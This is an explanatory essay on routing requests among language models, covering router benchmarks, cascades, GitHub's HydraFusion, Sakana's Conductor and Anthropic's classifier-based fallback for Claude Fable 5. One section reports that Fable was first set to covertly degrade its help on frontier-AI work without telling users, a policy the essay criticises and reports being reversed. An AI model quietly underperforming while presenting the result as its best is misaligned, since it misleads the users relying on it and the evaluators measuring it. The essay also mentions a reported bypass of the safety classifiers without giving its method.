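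Feng and colleagues also found that rankings change with the weight on cost. RouterDC ranked first on general questions when only quality counted, but tenth of eleven when cost mattered most. MLPRouter, a small neural network, ranked near the bottom on images and video when cost was ignored, but first once cost had a weight of 0.4 or more. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because a few of the tests were small (the video scores fit a test of 27 questions). Still, a company should compare routers at its own value of λ, because the most accurate router may not be the best one at that value.

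The same study tested routing inside teams of agents. In five team layouts, a router picked a model for each agent based on that agent's instructions. The best router averaged 76.5 percent on the general questions, compared with 71.5 percent when every agent used the largest model. GraphRouter did worse than using the largest model for every agent, perhaps because it had trained on ordinary questions, which look different from agents' instructions. None of the teams' averages matched the 80.6 percent that RouterDC achieved by sending each question to one model, which supports the case for using a single agent on short tasks.

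### The model that users prefer

All these tests depend on an answer key or a fixed way of scoring. If two models both correctly tell a customer that her headphones qualify for a refund, a benchmark would give both full marks, even though she might strongly prefer the shorter reply or the one that apologises.

*RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) describes a public website that ranks routers by such preferences. A visitor enters a question and a budget. Each of 19 routers picks one model that the budget allows, and the two models with the most picks answer the question. The visitor sees the answers without the models' names and chooses the better one, or marks them as equal or both bad. The vote changes a router's score only if the router picked one of the two models shown.

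By 8 June 2026, visitors had cast 109 votes. A version of RouteLLM had the highest rating, nearest-neighbour routing came third, and HybridLLM won only 18 percent of its comparisons. With so few votes among 19 routers, the order means little, and Lai and colleagues describe it as an initial snapshot. The method also gives no credit to a router that is alone in picking the only model able to answer a question, because that model gets too few picks to appear.

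Feng and colleagues ran a similar test with 15 people on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each person compared pairs of answers, and the team measured how often each router's choice matched theirs. Always choosing the largest model matched 42 percent of the time. A router that took account of each person's earlier choices reached 83 percent, but EloRouter, which ignores both the person and the question, reached 82. These users may have liked the same few models. The test used only eight conversations, too few to show whether personal routing is worth the extra effort.

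Both studies suggest that a router trained on benchmark scores can pick models that people like less. A router trained on people's preferences, such as ChatGPT's feedback signals, may instead pick models that give pleasant but wrong answers. A router for legal or medical questions should probably learn from checked answers, while one for drafting birthday messages can safely learn from preferences.

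### Judging a question before anyone has answered it

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) shows why good average predictions are not enough for choosing a model in advance. Suppose a cheap model is right 90 percent of the time, and a strong model that costs 25 times as much is right 99 percent of the time. A router that predicts 0.90 for the cheap model on every question is perfectly accurate on average, but its predictions don't identify which questions the cheap model will get wrong. To get 98 percent of answers right, this router must send 89 percent of questions to the strong model, which saves only about 11 percent compared with using the strong model for every question.

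A router that could recognise the cheap model's failures would do far better. It would send only about 8 percent of questions to the strong model, assuming that model gets 99 percent of those right too, and would cut the bill by nearly 90 percent. Almost all the value of routing therefore comes from telling apart questions that look alike.

Training does not reliably teach routers to choose the right model for each question. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports experiments in which the smallest model was the right choice for 79.3 percent of the questions. Three routers learned to choose it almost every time, so they were right about 79 percent of the time. Changing the information they received about the question made no difference. On a set of medical exam questions, the resulting system scored 39 percent, while a perfect choice of models would have scored about 83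 percent.

Lu and colleagues increased their training set from 23,000 to 302,000 questions, used a larger model to produce the vectors, and trained that model specifically for routing. These changes raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average across eight routers, leaving them 13 points below the oracle. Plain nearest-neighbour routing, given the larger data set and the larger model, matched the eight routers' average. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers need more information than the question alone, such as the beginning of a model's answer; cascades use the complete answer.

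Routing errors can also fall mainly on one group of users. In another of Elbakoury and colleagues' examples, a cheap model is right on 99 percent of questions but fails every question about how certain medicines interact. An owner who looks only at average accuracy will send everything to the cheap model. To avoid this, the owner has to measure accuracy separately for each type of question, or send the dangerous types to the strong model by a fixed rule.

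### Keeping the training data current

A router's predictions describe the models as they were when researchers collected the answers. If a supplier replaces a model, a router using the old scores may send questions to a model that has lost its advantage, or fail to send them to one that has improved. LLMRouterBench was dated when it appeared in January 2026, because its best single model was GPT-5 and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

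Updating the data is not necessarily expensive. Xue and colleagues added Gemini 3 Pro Preview to their pool for less than $50 in model calls and about half an hour of training on one graphics card. Running GPT-5 once on the larger LLMRouterBench question sets cost $416, and running Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $769. These sums are small for a company with many users. Reliably scoring models on the kind of requests the company receives may cost more, because customers' messages don't come with an answer key.

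Some routers can take in a new model without full retraining. UniRouter describes each model by its errors on a shared set of test questions, so adding a model only requires running it on those questions. Xue and colleagues combined this method with their quality-cost curves and added five models to a pool of six. The combined router could match the pool's most accurate model at 80 percent lower cost than UniRouter alone. It still needs a fresh test when a supplier changes a model or users start asking different kinds of questions.

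### How much of the oracle's lead is luck

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may get a question right once and wrong the next time. This inflates the oracle's score. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives an example with ten models that each have a 10 percent chance of getting a question right. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65.1 percent. This is the oracle's score, because the oracle is counted as right whenever any of the ten answers is right. A real router must choose a model before any of them has answered, so it will be right 10 percent of the time whichever model it picks. No router could gain the other 55 points, although they look like room for improvement.

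Chen measured the effect using 30 answers to each question from each of 11 open models. He compared the oracle with an ideal router that knows every model's true chance of success on every question but must choose in advance. The oracle scored 0.4 points higher on easy school mathematics, 3.5 higher on harder mathematics and 5.1 higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures assume that the models' random errors are independent. The models ran with little randomness, so the effect could be larger in products that use more.

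Single answers are unreliable as training data for the same reason. A router trained on one lucky answer from a weak model may learn to rely on that model. *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026) therefore recommends scoring several answers to each question and to reworded versions of it. This generally improved routing but required more model calls.

Luck of this kind explains only a small part of the gap that Lu and colleagues found between the oracle and the best router. When they asked each model every question ten times and counted it as right only if most of its answers were right, the oracle's score fell from 82.7 to 81.7 percent. About 93 percent of the gap remained.

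However, repeated sampling does not remove every kind of luck. A model that picks option C for no good reason may well pick it every time, so ten samples can make a lucky guess look like knowledge. GPQA questions have four options, so if 20 models each guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.7 percent of the time. In LLMRouterBench's small pool, the oracle scored 97 percent on GPQA, while the best single model scored 59. A router could use a lucky guess only if the same model also guessed right on similar questions, which is unlikely. Some of the oracle's lead is therefore unattainable even for a router with perfect information about each model's real abilities, and these studies do not show how much.

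## Claude Fable's automatic switch to a less capable model

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 switches models automatically to prevent misuse, whereas the routers in the previous section try to get the best answer for the price. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it judged that the model could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, so it added checks that pass risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A small number of vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of the checks removed.

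### How a request changes models

The checks are classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and stop Fable from responding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how they work for cybersecurity. A small detector called a probe first screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the probe flags a conversation, a language model trained for the purpose examines it, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. Like a cascade, this design saves computation by running the larger check only on flagged conversations.

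The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including saved memory, files, web search results and data from connected services. After a block, the app runs the request again on an Opus model, shows a notice, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn the switching off, in which case a block pauses the conversation until they decide what to do. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out the current rules for Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2:

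| Subject of the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry with both helpful and harmful uses, such as virology, toxicology and drug design | Opus 5 answers |
| A narrow set of tasks in building frontier AI models, such as designing AI chips | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Anthropic blocks the request, and no other model answers |

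Competitors could use extracted reasoning to train their own models, a practice called distillation. At launch, Anthropic passed suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8 as well.

The Opus models have their own checks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes risky biology and AI-development requests to Opus 5, and both models pass risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 also blocks the request, the user gets no answer.

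The weaker model limits the harm because it lacks much of the dangerous ability. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 percent of 250 trials, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent. Someone with a harmless request still gets an answer from a good model.

### Why most flags are false

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. It had made them stricter than it wanted so it could release the model sooner, and it warned that they would also trigger on some harmless requests.

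When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that the classifier catches 99 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 20 false flags for each true one.

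In general, if a share *p* of requests is harmful, and the classifier flags a share *t* of the harmful requests and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the number of false flags for each true one is

*f* (1 − *p*) / (*t p*).

Better detection would hardly help, because *t* is already close to 1. To produce only one false flag for each true one, the classifier would have to flag only about 0.1 percent of harmless requests. If flagged requests were refused, about 95 percent of the refusals in the example would go to people who had asked for nothing harmful, which is a good reason to hand those requests to another model instead.

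Some of these flags are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. The classifier also blocks work with both good and bad uses. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. A classifier that recognises this as virology is correct, even if the person asking is a vaccine researcher. Better classifiers can't fully solve this problem, because the same words could come from a researcher or an attacker. Anthropic therefore runs programmes that give verified security and life-science organisations looser limits.

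Since June, Anthropic has made Fable's cybersecurity checks stricter and its biology checks looser. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity checks, the US government imposed export controls on the model and Anthropic took it offline. It returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted from blocked biology content, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's testing.

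If the August update had reduced the false-positive rate in the example by 85 percent, from 2 percent to 0.3 percent, there would be about three false flags for each true one. However, Anthropic did not say how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, only that it still generally triggers on harmful content. The average also doesn't show the large differences between users. Someone asking about a blood test should now rarely see a switch, but Anthropic still advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

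Wrong flags can also cost customers money. In June, Anthropic did not charge for requests that it blocked before Fable had written anything. It now charges for those blocked by the biology, distillation or AI-development checks, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. A customer whose biology question is wrongly flagged may therefore pay for both the blocked request and the Opus answer.

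### The hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic at first had Fable itself answer requests about building frontier AI models, but with deliberately reduced ability and without notifying the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the system card. The possible methods included changing the user's prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour), and light retraining. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

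The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and protests began within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports some of them. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that such "secret sabotage" supported the view that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, argued that the limits could hold back people who build AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research.

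Anthropic backed down the day after the release, telling reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It said that requests in this category would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that software developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic's best argument for hiding the safeguard was that it would disturb fewer people. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company's developer account on X, ClaudeDevs, explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes time to make one robust. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release the model quickly "with very few false positives". The account warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests at first.

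But nobody outside Anthropic could have checked how rare the false positives were. A user who sees a notice can report a mistake, and Anthropic uses those reports to improve its classifiers. With hidden limits, a student whose training code came out badly might have blamed the idea behind it or concluded that Fable was poor at such work. People working on machine learning would also have had reason to doubt answers that weren't limited, because they couldn't have told which ones were. Avoiding these problems seems worth a few extra visible switches to Opus.

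Making the limits visible did not settle whether Anthropic should have them. The company's terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and it worries about speeding up developers who may lack adequate safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) that a spokesperson also cited national security. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, and Anthropic does not want Claude to help adversaries catch up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that the restriction was legitimate, even if Anthropic's motives were partly competitive, and that the serious mistake was keeping it secret.

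Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while denying it to others, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's lead would grow. This objection also applies to the visible version. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the category entirely.

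### Testing two models under one name

A test of Fable may measure a mixture of two models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, 20.9 percent of Fable's trials triggered a check and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3 percent, compared with 88.0 for Mythos 5 and 82.7 for Opus 4.8 alone.

If the switches had happened at random, and Opus had done all the work in those trials, Fable should have scored about 86.9 (0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7). It actually scored 2.6 points lower. The tasks that triggered the checks may have been harder than average, or some work may have gone wrong in the handover. Chance could also explain part of the gap. The checks hardly mattered on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-Bench, where Mythos 5 scored 80.3 percent and Fable 80.0.

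The same problem affects safety tests. Anthropic ran its main tests for behaviour such as deception on Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards, although it describes Fable's behaviour as a mixture of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. It then ran a smaller set of about 440 investigations on Fable with the safeguards on, all designed to elicit misuse. Over half of these conversations switched to Opus 4.8. Fable appeared harder to misuse than Opus 4.8, but much of that result must come from the classifiers and from Opus's answers.

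Outside testers can take a switch to another model into account if they can see it. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, listed its result as Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8", according to *Behold Mythos!* (2026) on DeepLearning.AI. If a limit is hidden, testers don't know to report it, and anyone who had used the first version of Fable to measure how well AI can do frontier AI research would probably have underestimated that ability. This is a serious problem because safety researchers watch that ability closely.

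Developers can also mislabel results, even when switching is visible. Customers who use Claude through the API, the interface for other software, get automatic fallback only if they request it. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that, at launch, a blocked request came back with status code 200, the ordinary web code for success, and a field giving "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A program that checks only for error codes could treat this as a normal answer.

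Developers who want a fallback must request it in every call, including those made by retry buttons and by each agent in a team. The first answer after a switch can include a marker in its content, but later requests in the same conversation go straight to Opus, and their answers have no marker. A company that logs only the model it requested will therefore record Opus's answers as Fable's. The usage data returned with each answer is a reliable record because it lists every model that handled the request.

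### A switch in the middle of the work

The classifiers check everything Fable reads, so a document the user did not write can change which model answers. Suppose a hospital manager asks Fable to summarise 30 papers on staffing, and one of them has a long section on toxicology. If that section triggers the biology check, Opus 5 will write the summary. Opus 5 will also answer her next question, about holiday rotas, because the conversation stays on that model. She can switch back manually, but the paper is still in the conversation and may trigger the check again.

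Long agent tasks give the checks more chances to trigger. If each request had a 0.25 percent chance of being flagged, a session of 20 requests would switch models about 5 percent of the time, close to the upper limit that Anthropic reported at launch. An agent task with 200 requests would switch about 39 percent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real flags cluster around certain subjects and most office work should trigger far fewer.

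The switch can happen well into a task. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on browser software, the classifiers flagged 407 of Fable's 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The classifiers are meant to interrupt such work, but if a harmless coding task triggers one, Opus 4.8 takes over the stronger model's plan, perhaps with half of the files already changed. A developer who later finds a fault needs to know which model made each change.

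With API fallback, a switch can happen in the middle of an answer. The text Fable has already written stays and Opus continues from there, so one reply can contain the work of both models.

When one agent in a team of Fable agents triggers the check, only that agent moves to Opus, which is less capable. Unless the orchestrator tracks which model each agent is using, it may keep giving the switched agent tasks better suited to Fable.

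### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI began using ChatGPT's router for safety, sending messages to a more careful model rather than a less capable one. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. Its main example was conversations showing signs of acute distress. OpenAI's tests had found that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

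On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI then judged that the fast model, GPT-5 Instant, handled distress as well as the reasoning model, according to a statement quoted in DigitPatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*. ChatGPT began sending Instant messages that showed distress, even when the user had selected the reasoning model.

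OpenAI's switch did not last as long as Fable's, but it was also less visible. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system chose a model for each message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that Turley's description covered any sensitive or emotional topic, a much broader category than acute distress.

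Many subscribers were angry. One complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. OpenAI published a help page about a "Used GPT-5" label, but a user posting in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* on OpenAI's forum found the switch hard to see in the mobile app. The user also claimed that ChatGPT was rerouting ordinary messages to save computing power. There is no good evidence for this, but users who can't see when or why a switch happened can't rule it out.

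OpenAI had some reason to be discreet, because a prominent notice that ChatGPT has changed models might feel like a rejection to someone who has just described a crisis. A small label on each answer would avoid most of that risk and still let users and researchers find out later which model had replied.

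## GitHub's HydraFusion: drafting, checking and escalating

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, added HydraFusion to its coding assistant Copilot as a research preview on 4 September 2026. A developer picks it from the model menu as if it were one model. For each request, HydraFusion chooses which models to use and in what order. It can therefore check a cheap model's finished draft before paying for a stronger model, whereas the routers that Lu and colleagues tested could use only the question.

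GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* describes three workflows:

- In the single workflow, one model does the whole task.
- In the cascade, an efficient model drafts a solution, and a quality gate either accepts it or passes the task to a stronger model.
- In the critique workflow, one model writes a draft, a model from a different family reviews it, and the first model revises it once.

### How HydraFusion picks a workflow

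HydraFusion uses signals about reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use to pick the simplest workflow that it predicts will be good enough. Renaming a variable might need only one cheap model, while a fault in payment code might justify a review. GitHub set the cut-offs using beam search, which builds a decision rule step by step and keeps only the few best versions at each step. GitHub compared every candidate rule with a fixed baseline on quality, cost and types of failure.

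Copilot already had a router called Auto, which picks one model for each request. GitHub's *Getting more from each token* explains how the company trained HyDRA, the part of Auto that judges the task. GitHub scored answers from a weaker and a stronger model to the same requests, and HyDRA learned which requests the stronger model answered better. Auto also considers which models are available and responding quickly. It changes models only at the start of a conversation or after Copilot has summarised the older messages. At other times a switch could cost more than it saves, because the new model can't reuse the computations stored for the old one.

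HyDRA solved 70.8 percent of a set of software repair tasks, the same as OpenRouter's automatic router, and saved 3.3 times as much. OpenRouter's router may be a weak baseline, since it came last in LLMRouterBench.

HydraFusion loses some of the benefit of cached computations whenever it brings in another model, and GitHub lists caching as something it still wants to improve.

### FrugalGPT and the quality gate

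Cascades of language models go back to *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). Computer scientists had already used cascades for tasks such as detecting faces, where the possible answers are known in advance. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to read a question and an answer and estimate the answer's reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. The cascade stops at the first answer that scores above a threshold.

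In FrugalGPT's main example, models had to predict the direction of the gold price from news headlines. GPT-J, a small open model, answered first, and the cascade accepted its answer if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise the cascade queried a second model, J1-L, and accepted any answer that scored above 0.37. GPT-4 handled the rest. J1-L's threshold was probably lower because rejecting its answer meant paying for GPT-4.

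This cascade cost 80 percent less than GPT-4 and was 1.5 percent more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because, on about 6 percent of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model such as GPT-J was right. When the aim was only to match the best single model, the savings were 98 percent on headlines, 73 percent on legal sentences and 59 percent on reading comprehension. The scoring model needs labelled examples that resemble the questions it will be used on. Such examples are easier to collect for headlines than for changes to a large program.

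Researchers have since tried gates that need less training. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes AutoMix, in which a model checks its own answer, and Agreement-Based Cascading, which escalates when several models disagree. Programmers can also run the draft against a set of tests. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that passing the tests does not prove the code is correct in cases they don't cover. Similarly, a gate that checks only whether an invoice summary contains a valid date and a numeric total will accept a summary in which both are wrong.

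### What the gate's mistakes cost

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 unit per task and is right 70 percent of the time, and a strong model costs 10 and is right 90 percent of the time. The gate accepts 95 percent of the right drafts and 20 percent of the wrong ones. The strong model solves 97 percent of the tasks that the cheap model gets right, but only 74 percent of those that it gets wrong. Out of 1,000 tasks:

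| Cheap model's draft | Gate accepts | Gate escalates | Strong model then solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (700 tasks) | 665 | 35 | 34 |
| Wrong (300 tasks) | 60 | 240 | 178 |

The gate escalates 275 tasks, or 27.5 percent. The average cost per task is 1 + 0.275 × 10, or 3.75 units, compared with 10 for using the strong model every time.

The strong model usually gets 90 percent of tasks right, but it solves only 77 percent of the escalated tasks because they are mostly the hard ones. The cascade's accuracy is therefore (665 + 34 + 178) / 1,000, or about 88 percent. Assuming 90 percent accuracy on the escalated tasks would raise that figure to 91 percent and make the cascade look more accurate than the strong model, at little more than a third of the cost.

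The error can be much larger. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a cheap model solves all the easy tasks, which are half the total, and a perfect gate escalates the rest to a strong model. The strong model would solve every easy task but only a fifth of the hard ones, so its average accuracy is 60 percent. Using that average to estimate the cascade's accuracy gives 80 percent, but the true figure is 60 percent.

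In general, if the cheap model is right with probability *p*, and the gate accepts a share *s* of right drafts and *f* of wrong ones, the cascade's accuracy is

*ps* + *p*(1 − *s*)*u* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*v*,

where *u* and *v* are the strong model's accuracy on tasks that the cheap model gets right and wrong. In the example, a perfect gate would raise accuracy to 92 percent at a cost of 4 units. Nearly all of the loss comes from accepting wrong drafts. The strong model would have solved about 44 of the 60 tasks with wrongly accepted drafts, whereas escalating 35 right drafts loses only one correct answer and adds 0.35 units to the average cost. To match the strong model, the gate could accept only about 9 percent of wrong drafts. GitHub's announcements give no such figure for HydraFusion's gate.

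A two-step cascade saves money if the gate accepts a larger share of drafts than the cheap model's price divided by the strong model's price. Here the break-even share is only 10 percent, before adding the cost of the gate. But Elbakoury and colleagues point out that hard tasks often use more tokens. If the strong model costs 20 units on each escalated task and still averages 10 over all tasks, the cascade costs 6.5 units per task, and the saving drops from 63 to 35 percent.

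A cascade can also check the cheap model before it finishes. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) lets a cheap model work on a software fault for three turns, which it usually spends finding the relevant files. A second small model then predicts whether the cheap one will succeed. On a scale where 1 means matching the strong model's success rate at the cheap model's price, SWE-Router scored 0.78 with one pair of models, 0.15 more than a version that read only the task description. When SWE-Router escalates, the strong model starts again from the original task, because reading a weaker model's reasoning can make it repeat the same mistakes.

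### Review by a second model

In the critique workflow, the reviewer comes from a different model family than the drafter so that the two are less likely to miss the same faults. Some risk remains, because models from different companies also make correlated errors. GitHub had already used cross-family review in Rubber Duck, a review feature for Copilot's command-line tool.

A reviewer can also make things worse by objecting to good work. Suppose it spots half of the wrong drafts and the drafter fixes 60 percent of those. It also objects to 10 percent of the right drafts, and the drafter spoils a fifth of those. Review then adds 9 percentage points and loses 1.4 if the drafter is right 70 percent of the time, but adds only 1.5 and loses 1.9 if the drafter is right 95 percent of the time. Fu and colleagues saw losses like this in their debate-style design. HydraFusion's selective use of review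 therefore makes sense if it can identify which drafts are likely to be wrong. Allowing only one revision also prevents long exchanges between the two models that the developer would have to pay for.

### Five rules for running the workflows

Of the five operating principles GitHub lists for HydraFusion, the most important for safety is that reviewers work in isolation and have no tools. A reviewer that could edit files might quietly change the code it was supposed to judge, leaving the developer with two models writing to one project. Malicious instructions hidden in the code could still influence the reviewer's opinion, but the reviewer can't carry them out. The drawback is that it can't run the program to test a suspicion. Only the models solving the task can use the shared workspace, subject to the usual permissions.

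Under a second rule, HydraFusion applies no changes if a workflow fails validation or the developer cancels it. For example, if the developer stops a task when a model has renamed a function in only three of the five files that use it, applying those three edits would break the program. The rule protects the code in the repository, but it can't reverse effects elsewhere, such as a message a command has already sent.

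HydraFusion also counts the cost of every step, including retries and fallbacks. If it counted only the model that wrote the final answer, it would leave out the rejected drafts and put the cost of the cascade above at 3.48 units instead of 3.75. The critique workflow would look cheaper still, since the reviewer never writes the final answer.

The other two principles deal with more ordinary failures. Each step has a time limit and a defined way to cancel it, so a stuck model can't keep adding to the bill. Before starting a workflow, HydraFusion checks that it is valid and that the models it needs are available. Otherwise, a cascade could reject a draft and then be unable to escalate because the company's administrator had disabled the stronger model.

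### The results against Opus 5

GitHub compared HydraFusion with Claude Opus 5 on three sets of coding tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the set of command-line tasks that Anthropic also used to test Fable. DeepSWE requires fixes across large code repositories, and CheckpointBench is GitHub's own test, based on real Copilot sessions.

| Test | Share of tasks solved, compared with Opus 5 | Estimated cost, compared with Opus 5 |
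|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 4.9 points higher | 67% lower |
| DeepSWE | 1.5 points lower | 36% lower |
| CheckpointBench | 0.1 points lower | 65% lower |

The smaller saving on DeepSWE is to be expected from a system that escalates hard tasks. At the prices in the earlier example, a cascade that saves 67 percent escalates 23 percent of its tasks, and one that saves 36 percent escalates 54 percent. HydraFusion mixes three workflows, so these escalation figures are not estimates of its real rates.

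The quality figures probably overstate HydraFusion's advantage. They are for its best tuned configuration, and GitHub had repeatedly refined the system on the same three tests. Picking the highest-scoring of several configurations tends to inflate the result, because the top score is likely to include some luck. If ten configurations are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. The gain on Terminal-Bench is also only four or five of its 89 tasks.

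All the models ran at a medium reasoning level. This keeps the comparison even, but a developer who pays for Opus 5 may well use a higher setting on difficult work. GitHub also named GPT-5.6 Sol as a baseline, but its results table covers only Opus 5.

The savings are more convincing, because luck and tuning are unlikely to explain a 65 percent difference, but they are still estimates from controlled tests. GitHub recommended the preview for substantial tasks that a developer could describe in a single prompt, and had not yet worked on long conversations.

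### From HydraFusion to Copilot Fusion

The preview began in Copilot's command-line tool. On 30 September, GitHub (2026) extended it to the Visual Studio Code editor and the Copilot app. GitHub also made the steps of each workflow easier to see and progress updates more frequent, so that developers could tell during a long task that HydraFusion was still working.

On 28 October, GitHub (2026) combined HydraFusion with Auto and released the result to all Copilot plans as Copilot Fusion. Developers choose between Standard, High and Max, which favour increasingly capable models. The quality gate is now a judge model, and when it rejects a draft, the stronger model starts from scratch, as in SWE-Router. Administrators can exclude models from Fusion or make Fusion the default. GitHub charges for every model Fusion uses, with a temporary 30 percent discount for paying customers.

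Fusion Max scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, within two points of Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5.5 at its highest setting. According to GitHub, Fusion Max cost about half as much per task and took about 40 percent less time. This comparison is better evidence than the September results because GitHub did not design the index. However, it compares two complete products, so some of the difference may come from how each manages files and tools.

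### What the developer can see

GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* explains that developers using Auto can hover over a response to see which model answered. They would learn much less from one model's name if the answer came from HydraFusion. In the September preview, the developer received a single response and a single set of changes, while GitHub's internal logs recorded each step's role, result, cost and delay. The later progress updates show more of the workflow as it runs. But someone who finds a fault a week later also needs to know whether a cheap draft passed the gate or a reviewer raised an objection that the drafter ignored.

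Markus Eisele, a Java developer at IBM, wants to influence the choice of model as well as see it. In *What It Takes To Trust Automatic Model Routing* (2026), published by O'Reilly, he admits that he likes to try each new coding model. His companion podcast, *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say* (2026), gives the example of a program that creates duplicate orders after a timeout. The setting that controls retries may be easy to find, but working out what happened after the other service had saved an order takes investigation. If the assistant gets stuck there, Eisele wants the option to ask for a stronger model or provide missing information. To choose between them, he needs to know what the assistant read, which claims it checked and where it made an assumption. A log of models and costs would give him only part of this information.

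Eisele also wants to compare the cost of reaching a change he can accept, because correcting a cheap model's work can use up the savings. In the earlier example, the cascade saves 625 units over 100 tasks but leaves about 2.4 more wrong answers than the strong model. If a strong answer costs $1, the cascade is worthwhile only if finding and fixing each extra mistake costs less than about $26, and half an hour of a programmer's time can easily cost more than that.

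## Sakana's Conductor and Fugu: models trained to direct other models

The Conductor, a model from the Japanese company Sakana AI, writes a new workflow for every question, whereas HydraFusion chooses among three that GitHub designed in advance. The Conductor has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the best models it directs, and it learned to direct them by trial and error. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) reported that a team led by the Conductor outscored each of its members on all seven tests in the study. In June 2026 Sakana released Fugu, a commercial product based partly on this method. Customers send requests to Fugu as if it were one model.

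### A plan in three lists

The Conductor normally plans work for other models instead of answering questions itself. It reasons about the question, then writes a plan of up to five steps as three lists, each with one entry per step. The first list names the worker for each step, the second gives the worker's instruction, and the third sets which earlier results that worker may see. A program then calls the workers in order and returns the last worker's reply to the user.

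In one example, the user wants a program that counts the "complete" subarrays of an array. A subarray is an unbroken stretch of the array, and it is complete if it contains every value that occurs in the whole array. The array 1, 2, 1 has three complete subarrays: the first two numbers, the last two, and all three. The Conductor wrote this plan:

| Step | Worker | Instruction | Earlier results the worker sees |
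|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 2 | Develop an efficient algorithm for the count | None |
| 2 | Model 0 | Implement the previous agent's algorithm in Python | All |

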